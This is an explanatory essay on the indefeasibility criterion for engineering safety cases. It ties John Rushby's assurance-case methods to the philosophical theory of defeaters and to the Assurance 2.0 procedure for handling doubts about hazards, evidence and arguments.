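# Indefeasibility in safety arguments: being sure that every hazard and every objection has been found

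## What a safety argument consists of

A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers prepare one for a reactor, an aircraft or a railway signalling system, and a regulator or a customer reads it before letting the system into service. A safety case meets the standard of indefeasibility when no new information would overturn its conclusion. The engineers therefore have to be sure they have found every way the system could do harm and every good objection to their reasoning.

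### The definition and where it applies

A widely quoted definition comes from British military procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Together, the argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard's eighth issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), keeps this definition almost word for word and adds a sentence extending the case to the system's whole life, and to its procedures and staff as well as its hardware.

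A safety case always concerns a particular use of a system in a particular environment. Proof that a vehicle is safe on a test range does little to show that it is safe on a crowded street. A system can also be called safe and still carry some risk. Under the 2007 issue, a contractor has to reduce each risk to a tolerable level, and then reduce it further until the cost of any more reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. British safety engineers call this level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

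According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online guidance for its project teams, regulators of almost all highly complex industries now use safety cases, especially where the processes are hazardous. Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) covers medicine, nuclear power, cars, rail, aviation, oil and gas, and defence. The ministry favours safety cases partly because its staff change posts often, and a written case preserves decisions that would otherwise be lost when the people who made them move on. When the case concerns a property other than safety, such as security, engineers call it an assurance case, but the structure is the same.

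The older approach was to prescribe the evidence and leave the argument unstated. Civil aviation still does this for software. Its guidelines, DO-178C, contain 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for programs whose failure would have only minor effects. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, remarks in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) that committees settled these objectives over successive versions of the document, and that nobody has a good account of why they chose these particular ones. In a safety case, the authors have to state their claims and explain why the evidence is enough, which gives readers specific points to disagree with.

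### The parts, on a small example

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses a deliberately trivial example, and with one addition it is enough to show all the parts. A team wants to claim that a piece of software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements lay down. The team has tested it. In outline, the argument looks like this:

- The software is correct. (top claim)
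  - The testing was adequate. (subclaim)
    - Test results (evidence)
    - A description of how the team chose the tests and how much of the software they covered (evidence)
  - The version that passed the tests is the version in use. (side claim)
    - Version-management records (evidence)

The top claim is the conclusion of the case. For a complete system, it would be that the system is safe in its intended use, and a claim that one program is correct would be several levels below it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) write in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that the purpose of a case is to give people justifiable confidence that the top claim is true. A subclaim is a claim that supports another claim. Evidence is whatever is at the bottom of the case: tests, analyses, reviews, historical records and expert judgement, which the ministry's guidance explicitly allows.

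Steps connect these items. A reasoning step derives a claim from other claims. The example has one, which is that if the testing was adequate and the tested version is the version in use, then the software is correct. An evidential step supports a claim directly with evidence. The example has two. In one, the test results and the description of the tests support the claim that the testing was adequate. In the other, the version records support the claim that the tested version is the version in use. Every step also needs a written justification of why the claims or evidence supporting it are enough.

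Rushby separates reasoning steps from evidential steps because assessors have to judge them differently. In an evidential step, assessors weigh all the evidence together. Good test results lend the claim some support, a good account of coverage adds more, and at some point the assessors decide that the total is enough to treat the claim as settled. In a reasoning step, every claim has to be true, so no amount of support for the claim about testing can make up for a false claim about versions. Engineers disagree about whether a reasoning step must guarantee its conclusion or only make it likely, and Rushby wants the guarantee. The example is again simplified, since tests alone seldom establish that software is correct, and a real case would rest on much more.

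The claim that the two versions are the same is a side claim, because it states the condition under which the testing has any bearing on the software in use. Logically, a side claim is another subclaim, since the step fails if it is false, and Rushby draws this one as an ordinary subclaim. The claim is missing from Rushby's first sketch of the example, where the version records directly support the top claim, alongside the subclaim about testing. Rushby then redraws the argument so that each step rests either on claims alone or on evidence alone. This requires writing down the missing claim, which lets a reviewer challenge it.

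Showing that software is correct does not show that the system is safe, so a safety argument must also address hazards. A hazard is a circumstance or state of the system that could lead to harm, such as a leaking fuel line, a speed sensor blocked by ice, or a pilot who misreads a display. Engineers search for hazards systematically, a process called hazard analysis, and record them in a hazard log. The case for the whole system then needs a step stating that the system is safe if the designers have eliminated each hazard in the log or reduced its risk far enough. This step also has a side claim that the log includes every hazard.

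Some of the measures against hazards become requirements on the software, and the small example starts from those requirements. Rushby notes that, as far as anyone knows, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes satisfied its requirements. The flaws were in the requirements, so testing the software against them could not have exposed the flaws.

Engineers often draw arguments like these as diagrams. In Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a node between a claim and its support gives the reason the support is sufficient. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals", and the "strategies" between them describe how the argument is divided, for instance hazard by hazard.

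### Weak evidence and missing considerations

A safety case can fail because it has too little evidence, even if that evidence is of the right sort and supports the right claim. For example, a team might run forty tests on software complex enough to need four thousand, or run tests that exercise only half of the program.

A case can also fail because something is missing from it. Suppose a team ran every test it should have and the software passed, but a developer then made a late change, so the program in use is not the one that passed. If nobody thought about versions, the case argues from adequate testing to correct software without the side claim that the tested program is the one in use. It also lacks the records that would have exposed the mistake.

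More testing helps when there were too few tests, but not when the team is testing the wrong version. Rushby complains that officials and journalists generally respond to an embarrassing failure by blaming inadequate testing, and thinks this misunderstands what testing is for in a safety case. It is meant to justify confidence in a particular subclaim, not to find faults. If there are too few tests, that subclaim lacks support. This is a real defect, though assessors know where it is, and people should treat the system as exposed to whatever would follow if the subclaim were false.

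That difference in visibility seems to deserve more attention than the difference in remedy. A reviewer can count tests, measure coverage and ask for more of either, and the team can decide in advance how thorough to be. But a missing consideration isn't visible in the document, so the case looks finished. It may even look better than a case whose writers considered versions and had to admit that their records were patchy.

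The line between the two defects is not perfectly sharp. Testers need some way to decide whether a test has passed, which software engineers call the oracle. If the oracle is faulty, even a thousand passes are worthless as evidence, and one could call this either bad evidence or an oversight. Rushby calls it an oversight because a faulty oracle removes the whole basis of the evidence, whereas a shortage of tests only weakens the evidence. The repair is to put evidence that the oracle is trustworthy beside the test results, which mean little without it. The version records belong elsewhere because they are independent of the results and can support a claim of their own.

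### The standard and the difficulty it raises

Rushby therefore requires the evidence in a case to be "both strong and complete". The evidence is strong enough if its weight in each evidential step passes some threshold. For completeness, Rushby proposed indefeasibility, an idea borrowed from philosophers who were trying to say when a belief amounts to knowledge. Rushby presented the proposal first at a workshop in Japan in November 2016 and then in the papers of 2017 and 2020. A safety case is indefeasible when its authors have identified and answered everything that could go wrong, with the system or with the argument, so thoroughly that no new information would change their judgement.

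Rushby almost immediately softens this to say that, "more realistically", the assessors cannot imagine any such information. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds a different qualification, that no "credible" new information would change the judgement. Both changes are larger than they look. Information that would overturn the case may exist whether or not the assessors can imagine it, and a hurried or unimaginative group will meet Rushby's softer standard sooner than a thoughtful one.

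Defence contracts have required less. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence required contractors to identify all hazards "so far as is reasonably practicable", which limits the effort required. The corresponding clause of 2023 omits that phrase and covers all hazards "from all credible causes", within an agreed scope of analysis. Under either wording, a contractor that searched competently but missed an obscure hazard could argue that it had met the contract's requirements, though not that its safety case had been indefeasible in the full sense, because the discovery of the hazard would be the kind of new information that indefeasibility rules out.

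Rushby raises the objection that there may be "unknown unknowns", so it is unclear how anyone could know that nothing has been missed. The small example illustrates the problem. The argument gained a side claim because somebody thought of versions, and another piece of evidence because somebody thought of the oracle. Someone else might ask about the compiler, which turns the source code into machine instructions, or about the processor that executes them. The team can deal with each question once somebody has asked it, but it cannot tell from its list of answered questions whether the list is complete. Likewise, when hazard analysts assert that their log contains every hazard, the assertion can be false even if every entry is sound, because they may have missed a hazard.

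## Undefeated belief in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers have long tried to explain why someone can believe something true, for good reasons, and still not know it. Rushby borrowed the answer that such a person is unaware of another truth that would undermine their reasons. Critics have looked for faults in this answer for decades, and some of the faults they found apply directly to an engineer's claim that a safety case has no unanswered objections.

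### Justified true belief

On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification requirement is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

Bertrand Russell's stopped clock shows that luck can get in anyway. In Rushby's version, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Looking at a clock is normally a perfectly good way to learn the time, so her belief is justified as well as true, yet hardly anyone would say that she knows the time. (Rushby dates the example to 1912. According to Griffin (2015), Russell's example from that year is about a man who believes, correctly, that the late prime minister's name began with B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour when it was Campbell-Bannerman. The clock came later,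 in *Human Knowledge*.)

Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) used examples like these to refute the definition explicitly. In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

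Both cases depend on the assumptions that people can be justified in believing something false, and that they are then also justified in believing what they validly deduce from it. Smith's bad luck should have made his conclusion false, but good luck then makes it true.

An obvious repair is to say that knowledge can't rest on a false premise. This rules out Smith's conclusions, but it is easy to build cases with no false premise. *In Gettier's wake* (Turri, 2012) describes a Dr. Lamb, whose student Linus pretends to own a Lamborghini. He shows her the title and lets her drive the car, which actually belongs to a cousin with the same name and birthday. Lamb concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini, which is true because another student owns one. Her premise that Linus owns the car is false. Turri then changes the story so that the cousin has just died and left the car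 to Linus, who hasn't heard. The premise is now true, but Lamb still doesn't seem to know that Linus owns the car, since her evidence comes from somebody who was trying to fool her.

### The no-defeater condition

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed a different repair in 1969. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson* (2013) sets out their definition, which covers any knowledge that rests on evidence. A person S knows a hypothesis h if and only if:

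- h is true;
- S believes h;
- some statement p completely justifies S in believing h, and no other statement defeats this justification.

In the initial definition, a true statement q defeats the justification that p gives S for believing h when p and q together do not completely justify S in believing h.

Peter Klein's 1971 definition is very similar. Williams (2016) quotes it in *Still a New Problem for Defeasibility*: S knows p at a given time if and only if p is true, S believes p, p is evident to S at that time, and there is no true proposition such that, if it became evident to S at that time, p would no longer be evident to S. Klein treats "evident" as interchangeable with "justified".

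For Alice, the defeater is the fact that the clock has stopped. If she believed that, the position of the hands would give her no reason to think it was two o'clock. For Smith, one defeater is the fact that Jones will not get the job, and for Lamb it is Linus's deception. None of these people has been careless. An unnoticed defeater prevents a belief from being knowledge, but the belief remains justified until the person learns of the defeater. Engineers who miss a well-hidden flaw can likewise be blameless and still not know that their system is safe.

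The idea predates Gettier. *Defeasibility and Gettierization* (De Almeida and Fett, 2016) cites Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 remark that people who claim to know something implicitly deny that further information would have changed their view. Rushby's wording half a century later is similar.

To test whether a truth is a defeater, one imagines adding it to the person's beliefs and changing nothing else. A case from Richard Feldman (2003) shows why nothing else should change. Smith is sitting at home and knows that the radio is off. A station is playing a Neil Diamond song, and Smith could find this out only by turning the radio on. So if Smith were justified in believing that the song was playing, the radio would be on, and Smith would not be justified in believing that it was off. A harmless fact about a broadcast therefore seems to deprive Smith of knowledge. De Almeida and Fett reply that Feldman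 has changed Smith's situation as well as Smith's beliefs, by imagining a Smith who is listening to music. If the actual Smith, sitting in silence, came to believe that some station was playing the song, Smith would still have every reason to think the radio was off.

### Tom Grabit and misleading defeaters

Lehrer and Paxson raised a more serious difficulty for their own account. A witness sees a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from the library, and concludes that Tom stole it. The light is good, the man is close by, and the witness knows what Tom looks like. Elsewhere, Tom's mother is telling people that Tom is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. In fact, Mrs. Grabit has dementia, Tom has no brother, and Tom did steal the book. The witness has heard nothing about what she is saying or about any of these facts.

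Surely the witness knows who stole the book. But Mrs. Grabit did make her statement, and if the witness learned only that, the belief that Tom was the thief would no longer be justified. Under the initial definition, the fact that she made the statement is therefore a defeater, and the witness doesn't know. Epistemologists call a truth like this a misleading defeater. The definition would cause the same problem for safety cases. If a laboratory with a broken gauge once reported that a sound valve had failed, the existence of that report would make the case for the valve defeasible, even if nobody had read it.

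Lehrer and Paxson's own solution was to require that a defeater be something the person is completely justified in believing to be false. Lamb has excellent reasons to think Linus owns the car, so the fact that he doesn't can defeat her justification. The witness has no reason to believe anything about Mrs. Grabit's conversations, so what she said cannot defeat the witness's justification. Lehrer and Paxson also added a clause so that her statement could not become part of a defeater when combined with an unrelated truth that the witness has reason to disbelieve.

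In later versions of the theory, a person knows something if the belief is true and justified and there is no *undefeated* defeater of the justification. In Williams's formulation, one truth defeats a defeater if believing both preserves the person's original justification. Mrs. Grabit's dementia is such a truth, because someone who knows about both her statement and her illness can still trust what they saw in the library. According to Klein, the statement was misleading because it undermines the justification only by supporting the false claim that there is a twin.

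The amendment seems to lead to a regress, because whatever defeats a defeater might have a defeater of its own. Suppose a clinic has confused Mrs. Grabit's file with another patient's, and the file describes her as healthy. Someone who learned of the file would have reason to doubt the dementia, and so to take her statement seriously again, until they learned about the confusion. The example could be extended indefinitely. John Pollock's definition of objective justification, which an appendix in the Gifford Archives quotes, requires an argument that is "ultimately undefeated relative to the set of all truths". This stops the regress in theory, because the test is whether the justification survives once every truth is taken into account. However, only someone who knew every truth could carry out the test.

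Even with the amendment, it isn't always clear which defeaters are misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells a case by Gilbert Harman in which Jill reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's supporters had already claimed on national television that the bullet killed someone else. Harman thought that Jill doesn't know about the assassination, because there is evidence against it all around her, which she missed by chance. Klein was unsure, and asked whether a single false newspaper story about Tom's twin would also deprive the library witness of knowledge, or whether it would take several. De Almeida and Fett accept that there is a gray area. They regard the theory's ability to accommodate people's different intuitions as a strength, but it is a drawback for anyone who hoped to borrow a precise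 test.

### Objections by Turri and Williams

Turri argues that the amended theory again counts Gettier's cases as knowledge. Lamb's evidence is Linus's performance with the car, and the fact that Linus doesn't own it defeats her justification. But the student in the back row does own a Lamborghini. Lamb's evidence and these two facts together justify the belief that at least one of her students owns one, since the second fact entails it. So the defeater appears to be defeated in turn, and Lamb knows after all. By the same reasoning, every Gettier case would count as knowledge, because in each of them the belief is true and some fact makes it true.

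De Almeida and Fett answer with Klein's later distinction between restoring a justification and creating a new one. Mrs. Grabit's dementia restores the witness's justification because it cancels the reason for doubting what the witness saw. The fact about the student in the back row leaves Lamb's original evidence as worthless as before. It would be a new reason for the same conclusion, but Lamb doesn't have that reason. This reply seems right, and Williams's formulation already includes it by requiring that the *original* justification survive.

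The distinction is useful for safety cases too. The team mentioned earlier had tested an earlier version of the program than the one in use. If the late change happened to be harmless, the new version is as good as the old one, and someone could write a sound argument to show this. But the team hasn't written that argument, and its tests still cover only the earlier version.

*Not knowing you know* (Williams, 2015) raises an objection that goes deeper, at least for engineers. It argues that the theory makes it impossible for people to know that they know anything about the world. Suppose someone knows that there is a computer screen in front of them because they see it. If knowledge consists partly in the absence of defeaters, then to know that they know, they must know that there are no defeaters. But many things could be defeaters, such as a tendency to hallucinate near electrical equipment,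 a trick of the light, or the object being a realistic copy of a screen. Williams sees only two ways to rule out every defeater. The first is by reflection alone, which can't be done for a belief that rests on experience. The second is to check that every truth is harmless, but nobody knows every truth. Since people plainly do know that they know things, Williams concludes that the theory is wrong. Arithmetic is an exception, because someone who understands why two and two must be four can see in advance that no truth could upset it.

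Two philosophers have defended the theory by attacking different premises. Borges (2016), in *A Failed Twist to an Old Problem*, thinks that people can know that there are no defeaters. Someone looking at the screen in normal conditions also knows that the conditions are normal, that they haven't taken any drugs and so on, which puts them in a position to know that nothing defeats their belief. Williams objects that reflecting on an experience can't reveal whether it is of a screen or of a realistic copy. Gordon (2021), in *What Does It Take to Know that You Know?*, leaves that dispute open and denies that people need to know there are no defeaters. They can know that they know something without having checked every condition that knowledge involves, just as people knew that their cups contained water long before anyone knew that water was H2O, and can recognize triangles without knowing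 that the angles add up to 180 degrees.

Gordon's reply is the better one, and it may well save the theory as an account of knowledge, but it does not help a safety assessor. Someone who certifies that a liquid is H2O, and not merely that it is water, needs to know some chemistry. Likewise, an assessor who certifies that a case is indefeasible asserts that there are no defeaters. Williams says nobody can establish that, and Gordon declines to defend it.

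### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke devised a puzzle, which Harman published in the 1970s, about whether someone who knows something can ignore objections to it. Suppose the library witness knows that Tom stole the book. Then Tom did steal it, so any evidence that he didn't is misleading. The witness can follow this reasoning, and it is sensible to ignore evidence that one knows to be misleading. So the witness seems entitled to ignore all future evidence of Tom's innocence. That is absurd, because it would allow anyone who knows something to be dogmatic about it.

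Harman gave the standard answer, which is that people can lose knowledge by acquiring evidence. The witness may reason this way while they still know that Tom did it. When they hear Mrs. Grabit's statement, and nothing about her illness, their belief about Tom stops being justified. They then no longer know that Tom did it, so they can no longer dismiss her statement as misleading.

In one of Klein's examples, Loretta has correctly worked out that she owes $500 in tax, and she asks her accountant to check. The accountant finds no errors but accidentally writes back that the return contains some. Klein thinks Loretta still knows what she owes before she opens the letter. Once she has read it, she should have doubts until she learns of the accountant's mistake.

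A safety team therefore can't ignore an incident report just because its case is sound. Rushby expects a finished case to make "nuisance" objections easier to dismiss, but only because the case already contains answers to them. The team has to look at each report to find out whether the case contains an answer to it.

Loretta's letter also shows a problem with the usual summary of indefeasibility as the condition that no new information would change the judgment. She knows what she owes, yet new information would change her judgment, at least for a while. Taken literally, the summary matches Klein's 1971 definition, which the case of Tom Grabit's mother refutes. Under the amended theory, new information may unsettle a judgment as long as further truths would restore it.

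### How indefeasible differs from true, certain and infallible

A belief can be true without being indefeasible, as Alice's is. But a false belief can't be indefeasible, if "indefeasible" means that no undefeated defeater exists. If a safety case concludes that an unsafe system is safe, then anyone who came to believe the truth that the system is unsafe would lose their justification for the conclusion, and no other truth could restore it. So a safety case with no undefeated defeater has a true conclusion.

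Certainty, in the everyday sense, is how sure somebody feels. In Turri's example, a dean goes insane and becomes absolutely certain that a colleague has not received tenure, when the colleague has. Loretta, by contrast, was right and had good grounds, but still wanted someone to confirm her figures. So two teams can have equally good safety cases even if one is confident and the other is nervous.

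A belief is infallible if the person's grounds leave no possibility of error. The witness's grounds in the library do leave that possibility, because everything would have looked the same if the thief had been Tom's twin. But Tom has no twin, so the justification stands. An infallible justification would have to rule out every twin Tom might have had, whereas an indefeasible one only has to survive the actual facts. Indefeasibility is therefore much more reasonable to ask of engineers, although the relevant facts include many about what could happen, such as that an aircraft's fuel line can leak, even if it never does.

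### What Rushby keeps and what he drops

Rushby tells the story of Tom Grabit and notes that the amendment seems to lead to an infinite regress. He then departs from epistemology, because philosophers are trying to define knowledge, which includes truth, and "truth is known only to the omniscient". The best that people can achieve is a well-justified belief. Gettier cases often involve weakly justified beliefs that turn out true by luck, which don't interest Rushby. If Alice's belief about the time were a safety case, reviewers would criticize it for not considering that the clock might be wrong, even if the time was right. So Rushby keeps indefeasibility as a test of whether a belief is justified well enough, and drops the requirement of truth.

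This division of labor is sensible, but it is harder to maintain than Rushby suggests. If indefeasibility means that no undefeated defeater exists, then it guarantees truth, as the example of the unsafe system showed. Anyone who established that a case was indefeasible in this sense would also have established that its conclusion was true, so if people can't establish truth, they can't establish indefeasibility either. To get a standard that people can apply, Rushby needs to weaken indefeasibility as well.

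In a footnote, Rushby considers a different account of truth, which would bring the two ideas together. Most people think a statement is true if it agrees with reality, but the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as agreement with the ideal limit toward which endless investigation would bring belief. The philosopher Cheryl Misak paraphrases this as what is "indefeasible", meaning that no amount of inquiry would defeat it. Russell complained that Peirce had confused truth with the study of how people come to know it. Rushby finds the account interesting for that reason, and remarks that two independent inquiries, fifty years apart, arrived at indefeasibility.

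The agreement is a little less striking than it sounds, because the word "indefeasible" comes from Misak's 2006 paraphrase and doesn't appear in the passage Rushby quotes from Peirce. Peirce's account also doesn't make the standard any easier to meet. A safety case follows a finite investigation with a budget and a deadline, and nobody can tell what an endless investigation would have found. But Peirce's account does suggest asking how far the investigation has gone, which is a more practical question.

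### Three readings of the standard

Rushby's papers contain wordings that amount to three different standards. The labels below are not Rushby's, and serve only to keep the three apart:

- On the strict reading, a case is indefeasible if no undefeated defeater exists, known or unknown.
- On the imagination reading, a case is indefeasible if the assessors cannot imagine an undefeated defeater.
- On the search reading, a case is indefeasible if a competent, diligent and independent search has found no undefeated defeater.

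The strict reading fits the literal meaning of "indefeasible" and captures Rushby's statement that, allowing for misleading defeaters, there is no new information that would cause people to change their evaluation. But nobody can check whether a safety case meets it, for the reason Williams gives. Suppose two teams build similar systems, analyze them with the same methods and produce identical safety cases, but one system contains a flaw that those methods could not reveal. On the strict reading, only one of the cases is indefeasible. An assessor who approved both would be mistaken about the other, but could not tell from the evidence which one it was.

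The imagination reading captures Rushby's softer, "more realistic" wording. Assessors can apply it by asking themselves whether they can think of a defeater. But if Alice has never considered that clocks stop, and nothing else about the clock seems doubtful to her, she can't imagine a defeater. Her belief about the time then meets the standard, even though this example showed why philosophers needed something stronger than ordinary justification. Unimaginative assessors also meet the standard sooner, so the same case could be indefeasible for a newcomer who has never seen a sensor ice over but not for an experienced engineer.

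Rushby probably uses "cannot imagine" to mean more than "has not thought of". Alice had not thought of a stopped clock, but she could have imagined one if she had tried. This reading is fair, but it makes the test depend on how well people search. Somebody then has to say how hard the assessors must try, what they need to know beforehand, and who should try besides the people who wrote the case.

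The search reading fits what Rushby wants assessors to do in practice, though Rushby never states it in a single sentence. To judge whether a hazard analysis is complete, they should consider "the method employed, the diligence of its performance, historical effectiveness" and similar evidence. The finished case should then go through "vigorous examination by multiple reviewers with different points of view", who look for defeaters. An outsider such as a regulator can find out who took part, what methods they used, how long they spent and whether they had a stake in the result, and can make the team search again if the answers are poor. Alice's belief fails on this reading because she never checked the clock.

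A search can meet all these conditions and still miss something, so a case can be indefeasible on the search reading and have a false conclusion. In the example of the two teams, if both searched well enough, both cases would pass, including the one for the system with the hidden flaw. Someone who hears that a case is indefeasible will probably think nothing can overturn it, but on this reading it means only that capable people looked hard for something that would and didn't find it.

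## Defeaters, hazards and contingencies

A search for objections helps only if the team can tell what each objection threatens and when they have answered it. Engineers and philosophers both call these objections defeaters, but use the word slightly differently. Lehrer and Paxson required a defeater to be true, whereas Rushby counts any claim that would make the original belief unjustified if someone believed it. An engineer can therefore record a defeater before investigating whether it is true.

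A hazard is something that could harm the people around a system. A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument that those people are safe. Both are contingencies, which here means anything that could happen or turn out to be true and would matter to the conclusion.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. Charles Weinstock and colleagues later added undermining defeaters when they applied the idea to safety cases. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarize the scheme, the three kinds challenge claims, steps and evidence respectively. The small argument about tested software is open to all of them:

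- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. "The software froze on Tuesday when two operators logged in at once" is a reason to think that the software is not correct, even if nobody can fault the tests.
- An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that a claim follows from its support. Before the team wrote down its side claim about versions, "the program in use is not the one that passed" was a defeater of this kind. It doesn't show that the program in use has a bug, and the test results are still accurate, but they are results for a different program.
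- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the support itself. "Half of these passes come from another project's test run" would be an example.

A defeater's label depends partly on how the team writes the argument. Once the side claim about versions is in the case, the objection that the versions differ contradicts a stated claim, so it is a rebutting defeater. Rushby's illustration is also hard to classify. It argues that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. A reviewer who owns a CD called *The Immortal James Brown* objects that not all men are mortal, and somebody replies that James Brown is dead. Rushby calls the objection rebutting, but it attacks a premise, so "undermining" would fit just as well.

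Engineers also don't always use the terms in the same way. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) apply "undercutting" to any evidence that is inadequate for its claim, including evidence from too few tests. The scheme is probably most useful for prompting reviewers to ask whether each claim could be false, whether each step could fail, and whether each piece of evidence is what it seems to be.

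### Graduated and noetic defeat

For the team responding to a defeater, it matters more whether further work of the same kind would help. Rushby calls defeat "graduated" when it would, as when there are too few tests. Defeat is "noetic" when something wrong or missing leaves the evidence without a basis, such as a fault in the oracle that judges test results. Noetic defeat also occurs in formal verification, which uses a program to prove mathematically that software meets its specification, if that program is unsound.

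Suppose a faulty version of the program would fail one in a hundred randomly chosen tests. It would pass 100 tests in a row about 37 percent of the time, but 500 in a row less than 1 percent of the time, so a longer run of passes is better evidence that the program is sound. But if the oracle reports a pass whatever the program does, a faulty program passes every test, just as a correct one does, and 500 passes are no better evidence than five.

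Indefeasibility requires engineers to manage graduated defeaters and eliminate noetic ones. They can't eliminate graduated defeaters because almost all evidence is partial. Testing, for example, only samples what a program can do. But engineers can decide how thorough to be and combine methods with different weaknesses. Testing checks interesting properties on a limited number of runs, while static analysis, which examines code without running it, covers every possible run but only for a limited range of properties.

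If a defeater is noetic, no amount of effort can make up for the flaw. The team has to find other evidence or make a more modest claim. For instance, it might show that the oracle is trustworthy or limit the claim to the outputs that the oracle checks properly.

"Eliminate" is a strong word for this, though. A team might test an oracle's trustworthiness by feeding it programs with known faults to see whether it catches them, but those trials are a sample too. The team has replaced a noetic doubt about the software with a graduated doubt about the oracle. That is progress, because they can now decide how much checking the oracle needs, but it depends on somebody having thought to question the oracle.

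### Defeated arguments and dangerous systems

Rushby says that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. The comparison is helpful, but a case can have one without the other. The team that tested the wrong version has a defeated argument, but if the late change was harmless, the system is as safe as before. Conversely, a possible leak in an aircraft's fuel line is a hazard, but it does not defeat the argument if the safety case already describes the leak, the sensor that detects it and the valve that shuts off the flow.

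Some defeaters concern the safety case itself rather than the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2021) includes one such defeater, the possibility that personal bias has affected the case. An author's bias could affect the case even for a perfectly safe system.

Investigating a defeater can uncover a hazard. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for a small drone, with the claim that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight. The defeater is that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated. At first this is only a doubt about a piece of evidence, the monitor's reading. But suppose the team tests some monitors and finds that they read too high in cold weather. A drone could then lose power over a crowd, and rewriting the argument would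 not prevent that. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a defeater is more properly a hazard if it requires a change to the system and not just to its safety case.

The team could recalibrate the monitors or require a larger reserve of charge. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) mentions a third option, adding a device that detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it. Whichever remedy the team chooses, they have also learned that their hazard log was incomplete. That defeats the side claim that the log contained every hazard, and it is a reason to ask what else the analysts missed.

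### What happens to a doubt

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and assessing safety cases, includes a procedure for handling doubts. Anyone working on a case can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, and a supporting software tool, Clarissa, shows it as a red oval. The doubt can start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but somebody must later investigate it and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific claim, such as that the justification for a step is inadequate. That claim then gets its own argument, with evidence for or against it.

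A defeater is "sustained" if the investigation shows that it is true. The team must then change the argument, and perhaps the system. They can keep the defeater in the diagram as a comment, marked as addressed, with a note on the problem and how they solved it. Some defeaters expose presuppositions that people rely on without noticing. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "unknown knowns", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. In these cases, the team may only need to write the assumption down and support it.

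If the defeater is false, it is "refuted", and the original argument stands. A team can refute a defeater with another defeater or with evidence that contradicts it. Refuted defeaters can stay in the diagram, because later readers are likely to have the same worry. If a defeater is true, or may be true, but matters very little, the team can instead accept it as a residual risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts about their own work to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. They report some disagreement about whether the people who approve a system should see the old defeaters. Their colleague Natarajan Shankar says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", but others want to know which objections the developers considered. The tool can show or hide the old defeaters, but hiding them seems a poor choice if the assessors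 are supposed to judge how well the developers searched for objections.

### How one doubt affects the whole case

Each claim in an Assurance 2.0 case has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the case has not settled the matter. The main rules are these:

- A claim that merely reports what a piece of evidence measured is true if the evidence is present.
- An assumption is true if the team has labeled it as an assumption and justified it.
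- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- The claim at the top of a reasoning step is true if all its subclaims and side claims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A false defeater has no effect. A true or unsupported defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, however much other support that claim has.

A defeater that points at a step or a piece of evidence affects the claim directly above that step or evidence. Suppose a reviewer attaches a note to the version records in the software example, saying they may be out of date. Nobody has investigated yet, so the defeater is unsupported. This makes the claim that the tested version is the version in use unsupported, and so the claim that the software is correct becomes unsupported too. In a case for a whole aircraft, the same happens to every claim above that one, up to the claim that the aircraft is safe. The claim that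 the testing was adequate stays true because it doesn't depend on the records, so the team can see where work is needed.

Most defeaters, even when true, only call a claim into question and don't make it false. For example, the versions may still match even if the records are out of date. Similarly, a false subclaim doesn't make the claim above it false. Suppose the argument says that if the testing was adequate and the versions match, the software is correct. If the versions don't match, it doesn't follow that the software is incorrect. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, and here it would mean condemning a system because its argument had failed. A defeater can make a claim false only when the team marks it as the exact negation of that claim. Marking defeaters this way also lets the team write arguments by elimination.

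The rules ignore how serious a doubt is, so a one-line query about a form blocks the top claim just as a report of a fire would, until somebody deals with it. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that the rules may not carry doubt far enough, since they carry it only upward. If a team has misunderstood what its top claim means, everything below may be irrelevant, but the claims there will still be marked as true. No calculation can decide which parts to rewrite, so Bloomfield and colleagues settle for rules that direct attention to the most likely places. Goal Structuring Notation has an extension for such challenges, but it leaves their effect on the rest of the case to expert judgment.

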